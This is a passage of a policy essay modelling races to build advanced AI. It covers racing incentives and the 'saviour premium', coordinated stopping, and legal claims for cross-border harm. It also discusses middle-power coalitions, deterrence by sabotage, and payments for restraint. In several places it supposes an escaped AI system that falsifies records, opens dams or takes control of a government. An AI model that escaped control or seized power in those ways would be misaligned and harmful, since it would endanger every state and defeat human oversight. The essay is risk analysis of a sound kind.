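With *D* at 200, a state whose rival has deployed can expect damage of 30 if it stays out and 55.5 if it deploys too. It would collect its system's value only if neither system failed, so the system would have to be worth about 49 to justify the risk. In Tan's race, the threshold for the same 15% risk is about 12. The damage cancels out only if the first deployment ends the race, as it might if AGI let its owner stop everyone else.

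The "only once" effect also gives a state less reason to be careful as its rival becomes more reckless. A system with a 15% risk of catastrophe adds 12.75 percentage points to the total risk if the rival's system has a 15% risk, but only 6 points if the rival's has a 60% risk.

### The saviour premium

A state may also believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief gives the state a further reason to deploy first, worth *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

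Suppose a state believes it has an 80% chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 75% chance. With *D* at 200, this five-point difference gives a premium of 10, equal to the cost of building the system, and the race threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. The premium grows with the damage a state expects from a catastrophe, so the government most worried about AI may be the one most eager to build it first.

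The premium exists only because harm spreads. If half of the harm spreads, the same belief lowers the race threshold from 37.5 to 31.25. If an accident harms only the state that builds the system, the threshold is 62.5 no matter how careless the rival is.

If a state's rival really will deploy and really is more careless, the world is safer if the state deploys first. But both states can believe this of each other, and then at least one of them is wrong. Racing also leaves less time to make a system safer. In Tan's formula, if a little over three years of safety research would give a state an 80% chance of success, deploying a year earlier would give it only 67%. Its risk of catastrophe would then be 33%, more than the 25% it had feared from its rival.

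Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Elon Musk, by Sam Altman of OpenAI and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. The worry about authoritarian powers is mostly about who would control the technology. If accidents harmed only the state that built the system, the saviour premium would disappear, but this worry would remain because a rival's control of the technology would still make losing the race worse.

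### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic bomb could cause a shared catastrophe. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, that the heat of the explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. Others feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025) recounts the episode in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drawing on the participants' memoirs and later histories.

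Compton's first reaction was that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He later decided that the project would stop if the calculations put the chance of disaster above about three in a million. The estimate came out slightly lower, and the project continued. Hans Bethe was convinced that there was no danger, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that the chance of a "miracle" was about ten percent. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that the reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased to hear it.

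A German bomb would have carried the same danger, because the danger came from the physics and not from either team's carelessness. By Tan's reasoning, an American leader who expected the Germans to succeed should have ignored it. Under Compton's limit, the damage counted in full. But the calculations never forced a choice, so nobody knows whether the Americans would have stopped. If they had found the danger to be real, they would also have had a strong reason to warn the Germans, which a state that feared only its own accidents would not have.

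Polborn calls the precision of Compton's figure "pure fantasy". Each model of the explosion gives a probability of either 0 or 1, so the question is how likely it is that the physicists chose the wrong model. Physicists did sometimes choose wrongly. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would do almost nothing. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate in 1942. The 15% figure that Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers is 50,000 times Compton's limit.

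### The most reckless player

In Polborn's model, several players develop versions of the same dangerous technology, and each decides how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful. A version that exceeds some level of power triggers a catastrophe for everyone, but no player knows what that level is. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

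A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every player therefore adopts the loosest restrictions, which are set by the player that values victory most. A government that did not care about winning would gain nothing by racing, but its caution would not protect it.

In Polborn's model, unlike Tan's, the damage does not cancel out. A player that goes further than everyone else also raises the risk to itself, which limits how far it goes. The strength of this limit depends on how decisive a small advantage would be. Polborn works through an example in which the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily with power. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, using Polborn's formula.

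| Number of players | Advantage matters moderately | Advantage is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A player whose system is 10% more powerful than its only rival's wins 57% of the time in the middle column and 95% of the time in the last. A developer with no rivals would take no risk in this example. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, two players with a nearly decisive advantage at stake would run a 27% risk instead of 42%. A worse shared catastrophe therefore makes the players somewhat more cautious, but the remaining risk is still enormous for such a small prize.

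Surprisingly, a race between two rivals is more dangerous than a race among ten. With more rivals, a slightly more powerful system is less likely to change who wins, but a player's own destruction is just as bad however many others die with it, so each player has less reason to accept the risk. Polborn shows that this result holds if no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

The result also depends on everyone facing the same hidden danger. If ten builders each had a separate 15% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 80%. Adding builders would then greatly increase the danger, so Polborn's result is a poor argument for letting more states join the race. The model also has a worse equilibrium, in which every player drops all restrictions because the others have. Polborn follows earlier work in expecting players to settle on the safest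 equilibrium, which seems optimistic for governments that distrust each other.

### When a visible stop is enough

In Tan's and Polborn's models, each player makes one decision, so none can respond when another shows restraint. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard. They write about firms but think their model may also apply to the United States and China.

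In the model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped, though the firms keep earning money from what they have already built. A firm left alone at the frontier keeps going as long as the growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. If another year of development carried a 10% risk, the firm would continue if that year raised profits by 20% but stop if it raised them by only 8%.

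Once both firms reach the point where a lone firm would stop, either can safely stop first, because the other will see it and, now alone, will prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, no equilibrium goes beyond that point. The extension of Tan's model above treated *q*, the chance that the rival deploys, as fixed. Here *q* can change, because a state that stops also changes what its rival wants to do. The race is still not safe, because the firms run all the risks on the way to the stopping point and always go at least as far as a lone firm would.

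The result weakens if firms learn about a stop late or doubt each other's rationality. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to come sooner or later. If each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, the outcome depends on how strong the suspicion is:

- If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
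- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for confirmation before it stops too, and if both firms wait, neither stops. The problem disappears if monitoring becomes faster still.

### How much danger makes rivals slow down

The later model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. As described earlier, firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and always hold back when it is high. The boundaries between these outcomes are easy to calculate in the simplest case, where the danger is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

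Suppose that a firm's profits grow 20% a year if it develops at full speed while its rival stands still, and that a rival developing at full speed takes 10 points off that growth. Suppose too that safety research advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow 10% a year. If both develop only as fast as safety research advances, their profits grow 5%. Holding back together therefore costs each firm 5 points of growth, which is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. If the risk is lower, restraint cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did.

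Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 10%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader sets the level of danger and can make the world safe until the rival catches up. Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, since a firm loses less by holding back. If safety research advanced 80% as fast as a racing firm, the two boundaries would drop to 2% and 4%. With a constant danger, both fall towards zero as safety research approaches the speed of a racing firm. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as the leading firm pulls ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium when the danger grows slowly enough, however close safety research comes to that speed.

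Firms also keep racing if they start far beyond what safety research can handle, because they would lose too much growth by waiting for it to catch up.

In the model, pacing also fails if firms can keep new systems secret for too long before release, because one firm can build up too large a lead before its rival notices. If future profits are discounted at 12% a year, the longest period of secrecy that still allows pacing is about 17 months at a risk of 5.5% and about seven months at 5.2%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

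These results are compatible with Tan's, which concern a final moment when one deployment decides the outcome and nobody has time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh describe a dangerous period with many chances to slow down. The approach to highly capable AI could easily include both, in which case restraint would be much easier to arrange in the early years than in the last weeks.

### Rivals that are behind

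States in a race are rarely equally advanced. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up. If the states are very hostile and the trailing state is close behind, it may cut corners on safety and risk an accident to try to take the lead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

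A state may risk a catastrophe that would harm it too if doing so sufficiently improves its chance of winning. Suppose, as an invented example, that cutting corners adds 15 percentage points to the risk of a shared catastrophe. A capable state that is behind would win 10% of the time by being careful and 40% by cutting corners. Because it gains 30 points, it would cut corners if it considered defeat more than half as bad as catastrophe. If it caught up, it might win 50% of the time by being careful and 65% by cutting corners. It would then cut corners only if it considered defeat worse than catastrophe. A state too weak to win more than 15% of the time even by cutting corners has very little to gain from doing so.

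A large American lead over China would not obviously make the race safer, and neither would a small one. The effect depends on whether each government thinks losing would be worse than a catastrophe, and on whether the trailing state still has a real chance of winning.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, because states that had been holding back may start to use it. This could happen with the numbers used for Tan's model. Suppose the system is worth 40 and the rival would wait. At an 80% chance of safety, nobody deploys and nobody is hurt. If research raises the chance to 90%, the state can expect to gain 36 − 10 − 20 = 6 by deploying, so it does. If the harm is fully shared, the other state can expect to lose 20, which leaves the two together worse off than they were with the less safe technology.

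### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

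The announcement is a small test of these theories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. That fits Tan's assumption that time makes a system safer. But a company would have little reason to give up time on its own if every rival would press ahead regardless.

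Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining very substantial. The essay, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports this estimate, says it is probably slightly too low, and notes that Anthropic's other research and development has not stopped.

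The waiting period would do more. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, applied to new models throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

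A delay of a few days barely weakens Anthropic's position, so it is weak evidence that companies will sacrifice a lead for safety. It may matter more as a signal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first. If China would keep developing AI whatever it saw the United States do, as Tan assumes of a rival, an American pause would only give up the lead. If China would rather stop than advance alone, as in *Racing to Ruin*, the pause could work only if China saw it and believed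 it.

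## States that do not build: their exposure, their legal claims and their means of pressure

The United States and China can choose how fast to develop AI. Most other states cannot, because they have no project that could win the race or slow it by pausing. They have no say in the risk a builder takes and no first claim on the prize. If a builder's project adds a probability *p* of an accident that does damage *D* at home, and each other state suffers a share *s* of that damage, then each non-builder bears an expected loss of *psD* on top of the builder's own *pD*, even if its government does not know about the project. If a second builder adds a separate risk of global catastrophe, the danger rises for every country, including those that build nothing.

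### Fear of an accident and fear of success

A non-builder may also lose if the builder succeeds. Forethought, a research group, gives the example of the United States producing 99% of world output once its companies have superintelligence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, points out that an AI power could tax its AI companies to support workers who lost their jobs. Other countries could do little if the money that used to pay their workers went to American laboratories. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. A weaker state may then be left with what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager": allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects the ally's sovereignty after it wins.

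Suppose a project has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the builder $5 trillion, and *s* for one non-builder is 0.2. The accident would cost the non-builder $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. Suppose that if the project succeeds, the non-builder gains $50 billion from cheaper services but loses $150 billion in industry and bargaining power, a net loss of $100 billion. At a 90% chance of success, this adds $90 billion to its expected loss. The table shows the total, and the total if engineers cut the accident risk to 1%.

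| Non-builder's expected loss | Accident risk of 10% | Accident risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Private harm (*s* = 0) | $90 billion | $99 billion |
| *s* = 0.2 | $190 billion | $109 billion |

If an accident would harm only the builder, this country has only the builder's success to fear, and safer engineering leaves it worse off by making that success more likely. Once *s* is above 0.02, an accident would hurt the country more than the builder's success would, so the country gains when the builder takes more care. A close ally that expected to benefit from the technology would want the project to be safe whatever the value of *s*.

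Inspections and safety standards reduce the danger of an accident, but they don't protect a country from another state whose AI system works. To protect itself from that state, the country needs access to the technology or a promise it can rely on. Stopping the project would address both dangers.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law already requires a state not to let activities on its territory do serious harm in another state. *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, sets out in 19 articles what this requires before any accident happens, and explains each article.

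The articles concern lawful activities that risk significant harm to another state, whether or not the two share a border. The risk can be a small chance of disaster or a large chance of lesser damage. The state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or minimize the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that has made its best efforts does not breach it merely because an accident happens. The duty includes looking for dangerous activities, so a government could not plead ignorance of what its laboratories were doing if it had never asked. It also covers regulating private companies. After an accident at the Sandoz chemical company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

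Most of the other articles, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), are about procedure. A state must assess the possible harm abroad before it authorizes a dangerous activity. If the risk is significant, it must notify the countries likely to be harmed and wait up to six months for their reply. In an emergency, it must warn them without delay. A country that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to suspect such a risk can ask for the same treatment. If refused, it can demand consultations and ask the other state to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. During consultations, the states also consider how much each is prepared to contribute to the cost of prevention.

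If the talks fail, the builder may go ahead without the other countries' consent, as long as it takes their interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could cover nearly everything a laboratory knows about its best model. A builder would probably resist the six-month wait too, since it is at least twice as long as the legal waiting period Amodei has proposed for new models.

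The articles apply only to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the danger that the weapons will explode in storage, but not the danger that a government will fire them, because that is a policy decision. By the same reasoning, a state that does not build AI could invoke the articles over the escape of another state's system, but not over a government's use of a working system to dominate other states. The articles also do not cover the loss of an industry to cheaper American services.

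An escaped system might not qualify either. The Commission requires the activity to have a physical quality, and the harm to follow from it "in response to a natural law". A lawyer could argue that a data center is physical and that a system that opened the gates of a dam would cause physical damage. That argument would be harder to make about falsified bank records. Open-weight models raise a further problem, because the state where an activity takes place has the duty to prevent harm. If a company in India runs a Chinese model and the model harms people in Nepal, both India and China might deny that the duty is theirs.

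The International Law Commission deliberately limited its draft articles on preventing transboundary harm to activities that could harm other states, so if AI accidents harmed only the state that built the system, other states would have no claim under them. The articles are also only drafts, and the Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

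The underlying duty has firmer support. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice affirmed in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change that states must prevent significant damage to the environment, as UNRIC's *Climate* reports. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the court held that states must take more care when the possible harm is more likely and serious, and that they can't disregard plausible signs of danger. A University of Auckland summary adds that the court described the standard for climate change as "stringent". This would help a country worried about AI, but the opinion is about the environment, and no one knows whether the court would apply it to software.

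Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. This argument doesn't depend on how far an accident would spread, because a government also has to protect the lives of its own people. Its weakness is that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires.

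### Trail Smelter and Cosmos 954

Canada has both faced and made claims for accidental harm across a border. In the first case, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulfur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops, trees and soil. A private company owned the smelter, but the two governments handled the dispute. In 1928 they referred it to a joint commission, which recommended in 1931 that Canada pay $350,000, according to iPleaders, a legal education site. A United Nations summary shows that the commission counted damage to property but not lost taxes, trade or professional income.

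The fumes kept coming, and in 1935 the governments agreed to set up a tribunal with an American, a Canadian and a Belgian member. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage since 1932, according to InforMEA, an environmental law database. In 1941 it declared that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This applies only if the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal also set rules for running the smelter. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that the tribunal found no international ruling on a similar case and relied mainly on lawsuits between American states. The process took 13 years, although the smelter stood in one place and its emissions were known.

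In the second case, a Soviet satellite called Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Soviet engineers had designed its nuclear reactor to destroy itself on re-entry. Canada said in its statement of claim, published in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), that Moscow gave no warning. On the day of the breakup, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that there should be no sizeable hazard, but searchers later found fragments with lethal levels of radioactivity.

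The search and cleanup lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, because it left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, as well as American help worth an estimated $3 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the cost. Schwartz and Berlin note that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

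Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined a 1972 convention that makes a state absolutely liable for damage its space objects do on the ground, so Canada did not need to prove carelessness. It did have to show that the debris came from the Soviet satellite, which was easy because Soviet officials admitted it and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. Canada also argued that its costs were reasonable, that the crash had caused them and that it could calculate them with reasonable certainty.

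### When the payer or the court is gone

In both cases the payer was in good condition after the accident, and even the larger bill, Canada's for the satellite cleanup, was less than C$14 million. In a January 2026 study comparing AI with vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear power and environmental damage, Tran argues that the usual ways of compensating victims work best for small, well-understood accidents. Private insurers do well when victims are easy to identify and their losses easy to count, and some are already testing policies for chatbot errors. After a nuclear accident, the state may have to pay what insurers can't. A fast-moving accident that hit many countries would be more like a financial crisis, in which governments have strong incentives to act alone.

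Even a small claim can be hard to pursue. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Although the case involved only one victim and one company, it was unclear which country's courts and laws would apply. If several firms in different countries had trained, adapted and deployed a system, it would also be hard to establish whose mistake caused the harm. Tran notes that the European Union has revised its product liability rules to take account of such difficulties, but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

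For a catastrophe, the larger problem is that the builder may be unable to pay. In the earlier example, a state stands to gain $300 billion from a system with a 4% chance of an accident that would cost $5 trillion at home and $5 trillion abroad. Its expected loss at home is $200 billion, so it builds. If it also had to pay for all the foreign damage, its expected cost would be $400 billion and it would not build. But after losing $5 trillion, it might be able to pay other countries only $500 billion. Liability would then raise its expected cost to $220 billion, and it would still build.

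Claims made after an accident therefore work best when *s* is high because the builder has suffered little, as when an exported hospital model fails and its makers lose only some sales. They work worst when the accident ruins the builder too. If an AI system had taken control of the builder's government, officials there might have no power to pay. A global collapse might leave no court to hear the claim, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring it.

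Tran considers several remedies from other fields. One is strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, as with Cosmos 954. Another is a compensation fund that many parties pay into. A fund that collected its money before an accident and kept it outside the builder's country could survive the builder's ruin, but not a collapse of the world's financial system. Tran doesn't propose a particular design because political and economic barriers make a binding agreement unlikely, though a severe enough crisis might briefly make states willing to cooperate. The International Law Commission prefers prevention to compensation because money often can't restore what an accident has destroyed.

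### A coalition against superintelligence

Some non-builders could try to stop the project instead of seeking compensation later. In late 2025 two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed a coalition of middle powers (countries with some economic or political weight that are not superpowers). The coalition could start without the United States or China.

Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to other countries and limit imports of those countries' AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. That goes much further than the 2001 articles, which give other states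 no power to forbid an activity.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. Its aim is to bring every country into an inspection system like the one in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. According to MIRI's *Summary*, that treaty would also allow sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The proposers hope that the superpowers will eventually join, because each could badly weaken the other by joining and neither would want to be the last one outside. They accept that economic pressure may fail if a superpower already believes superintelligence is within reach.

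The risk of an accident that harms every country would help hold together a coalition of states that do not build. A superpower could calm one country's fear of domination by guaranteeing it access or promising to respect its sovereignty, but it could not offer that country protection from an escaped system. If accidents harmed only builders, the members would share only the fear of domination, and each could make its own deal with the superpower. Their claim of self-defense would also be weaker, since an accident would not threaten them.

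States that share a danger may still leave a coalition formed to prevent it. Suppose each member expects to lose $100 billion from an accident unless the project is stopped, the coalition has a 70% chance of stopping it, and membership costs each state $40 billion in lost trade and retaliation. The coalition is then worth $70 billion in safety to each member. A member whose departure would destroy the coalition does better to stay. But if the others would still have a 60% chance without it, it does better to leave, giving up $10 billion in safety to save $40 billion.

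The 20% threshold helps, because countries don't have to impose sanctions until enough others have joined, and a coalition that barely meets the threshold would fall below it if any member left. But a superpower could offer a crucial member a deal worth $50 billion, more than the net $30 billion it gains by staying. The coalition could punish members that leave, though that might discourage countries from joining.

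Leicht calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and considers the rewards for defecting too great. Leicht's evidence includes the European Union's AI Act, which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. If the rules become a burden, Leicht expects AI companies to turn to the American government for help, and sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. Countries that make important parts of the chip supply chain have real leverage, but Leicht thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

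### Threats to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that doesn't need a coalition. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or by force. The paper's name for this, "mutual assured AI malfunction", refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side knows that an attack would bring about its own ruin. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the builder to lose control of the system or to keep it. They criticize plans for an American "Manhattan Project" for assuming that other states would accept lasting inferiority or extinction without trying to prevent it.

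Few non-builders could carry out such a threat. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to do so, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

Fear of an accident adds most to the threat of sabotage from states that would lose little from the builder's success, and many of those are the builder's allies. Suppose a project has a 15% chance of an accident that would cost another state 100 units if the harm spread, and that state could stop the project by sabotage at an expected cost of 20 in retaliation. A hostile state that thinks the builder's success would also cost it 100 expects to lose 100 if the harm is shared and 85 if it is private, so it has reason to attack in either case. A friendlier state that thinks the builder's success would cost it only 10 expects to lose 23.5 if the harm is shared and 8.5 if it is private,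 so it has reason to attack only if the harm is shared.

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that this kind of threat or sabotage would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate comes from multiplying three others:

- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- 60% that China would then act
- 60% that the United States would back down

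One of Delaney's reasons for the first estimate is that a superintelligence beyond American control could disempower both countries. Delaney also notes that there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Mazarr also fears that both would watch each other's laboratories so anxiously that a misunderstanding could lead to an attack. Delaney replies to similar objections that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places and that a vague threat can deter. For example, Russian pilots are cautious even though they don't know exactly what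 would make a NATO country shoot them down.

Such threats also depend on governments believing in the danger. Mazarr thinks that neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden, decisive change in the balance of power. Delaney says many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to build it. President Donald Trump does appear to believe that the winner in AI will gain a great advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that expects such an advantage but doesn't expect an accident has a reason to race, or to seek favors from the likely winner, and little reason to join an embargo.

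### Seeking access instead

Some writers advise middle powers to prepare for advanced AI instead of trying to stop it. Leicht wants them to strengthen their defenses against misuse and plan for the economic effects. Mazarr recommends that the United States protect its infrastructure, improve its cybersecurity and prepare to recover from disasters. Any country could take these steps without anyone else's permission, and they would reduce its exposure even if its neighbors did nothing. They would help much less against a system that no state could resist.

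A Chatham House study describes a scenario in which a middle power commits itself to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access. Forethought proposes that American allies drive a harder bargain, because the United States needs them to beat China. The allies would host data centers, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. In return, their companies would get the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If the United States refused, the allies could sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

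Later, the allies would ask for a way to disable American data centers if the United States cut off their access, and for a superintelligence that would refuse to help crush them. Forethought concedes that making the second demand truly binding would require the United States to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which Americans might consider insane.

This plan mainly addresses the fear that a builder will succeed, and parts of it would make an accident worse. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI is harder for the United States to cut off, but it is also more exposed if the AI fails. Selling chips to China would be fairly safe if accidents harmed only builders, but if they harmed everyone, the sale would add to the seller's own danger by helping a second racer. Guaranteed access would not protect a country from a system that had already escaped.

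Forethought thinks that middle powers should ask for a pause if the United States seems about to dominate the world. But it expects that the United States may refuse, and it considers a pause only temporary because someone will eventually build superintelligence. A country that supplies chips could also make more modest demands. Along with access, it could ask for safety test results, advance notice of dangerous experiments and the prompt emergency warnings that the 2001 articles call for. The builder could continue its work, so it would have less reason to retaliate than it would have under an embargo.

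## Who should pay whom for restraint

Safety test results and emergency warnings cost a builder little. Giving up the system would cost it the whole prize, and few governments would do that for nothing. Money for restraint could move in three directions:

- A leading state could pay a lagging one to give up building.
- States that build nothing could pay a builder to stop.
- A builder could pay states that build nothing for the risk it imposes on them.

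A state that isn't building the system but fears an accident might pay the builder or collect money from it. Who pays depends on whether the builder has a right to go ahead, and how far an accident would spread determines the amount.

### What it costs to stop a builder

A state's reservation price is the smallest payment for which it would give up building. A self-interested state that expects to gain *b* from building and to suffer *k* in accident damage at home needs at least *b* − *k* to stop. If *k* is larger than *b*, the price is zero. The spillover share does not affect the price, because the builder ignores damage abroad.

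A non-builder may have two reasons to pay. It would lose *d* in trade, security and standing if the builder succeeded, and its expected loss from an accident is *sk*. It would therefore pay up to *d* + *sk* to stop the project.

Suppose *b* is 100, *k* is 40, and each of four non-builders has a *d* of 10. The builder's price is 60. If an accident would harm only the builder, the four would together pay at most 40, so there is no deal. They would pay up to 120 if half the harm spreads and up to 200 if all of it does. A deal becomes possible once *s* passes 0.125. The payment could fall anywhere between the builder's price and the most the others would pay, so a builder that bargained well could take nearly everything the non-builders gained from being safe.

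If *k* is 120 and the builder knows it, the builder should stop without any payment. If the builder instead believes *k* is 40, the non-builders could offer it 60, or they could first pay for testing that might change its mind. Testing that cost 10 would be worth trying even with only a one-in-four chance of persuading the builder.

Other states can also pay a builder to take more care. Suppose a safer design would cost the builder 30 and halve the risk of an accident. The builder would save 20 in expected damage at home, so it would need another 10 to choose the safer design. If half the harm spreads, the four non-builders would gain 10 each, so together they could pay the builder 10 and still benefit. If an accident would harm only the builder, the others would have no reason to contribute.

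### The right to build and the right to be safe

So far the non-builders have paid because the builder was free to go ahead. Suppose instead that the builder must pay for the accident risk it imposes abroad. If half the harm spreads, the builder would owe each of the four non-builders 20, or 80 in all. That is more than the 60 it would gain, so it stops without being paid.

The economist Ronald Coase analyzed this kind of conflict in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighboring farm and destroy crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, each extra steer costs the rancher the damage it does. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer money for a smaller herd, and keeping an extra steer means giving up some of that money. If the two can bargain at no cost, the herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the rule determines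 only who pays.

The table applies this to the builder and the four non-builders. In the last column, the builder owes compensation for accident risk but not for the advantage it would gain over other states.

| Spillover share | If the builder has a right to build | If it must pay for accident risk abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It builds | It builds and owes nothing |
| 0.25 | It stops for a payment of 60 to 80 | It stops for a payment of 20 to 40 |
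| 0.5 | It stops for a payment of 60 to 120 | It stops unpaid |
| 1 | It stops for a payment of 60 to 200 | It stops unpaid |

The builder makes the same decision in both columns of every row. At a spillover share of 0.25, the builder would owe 40 for accident risk and still have a net gain of 20 from building. The non-builders would each still lose 10 in standing, so together they would pay up to 40 more to stop it.

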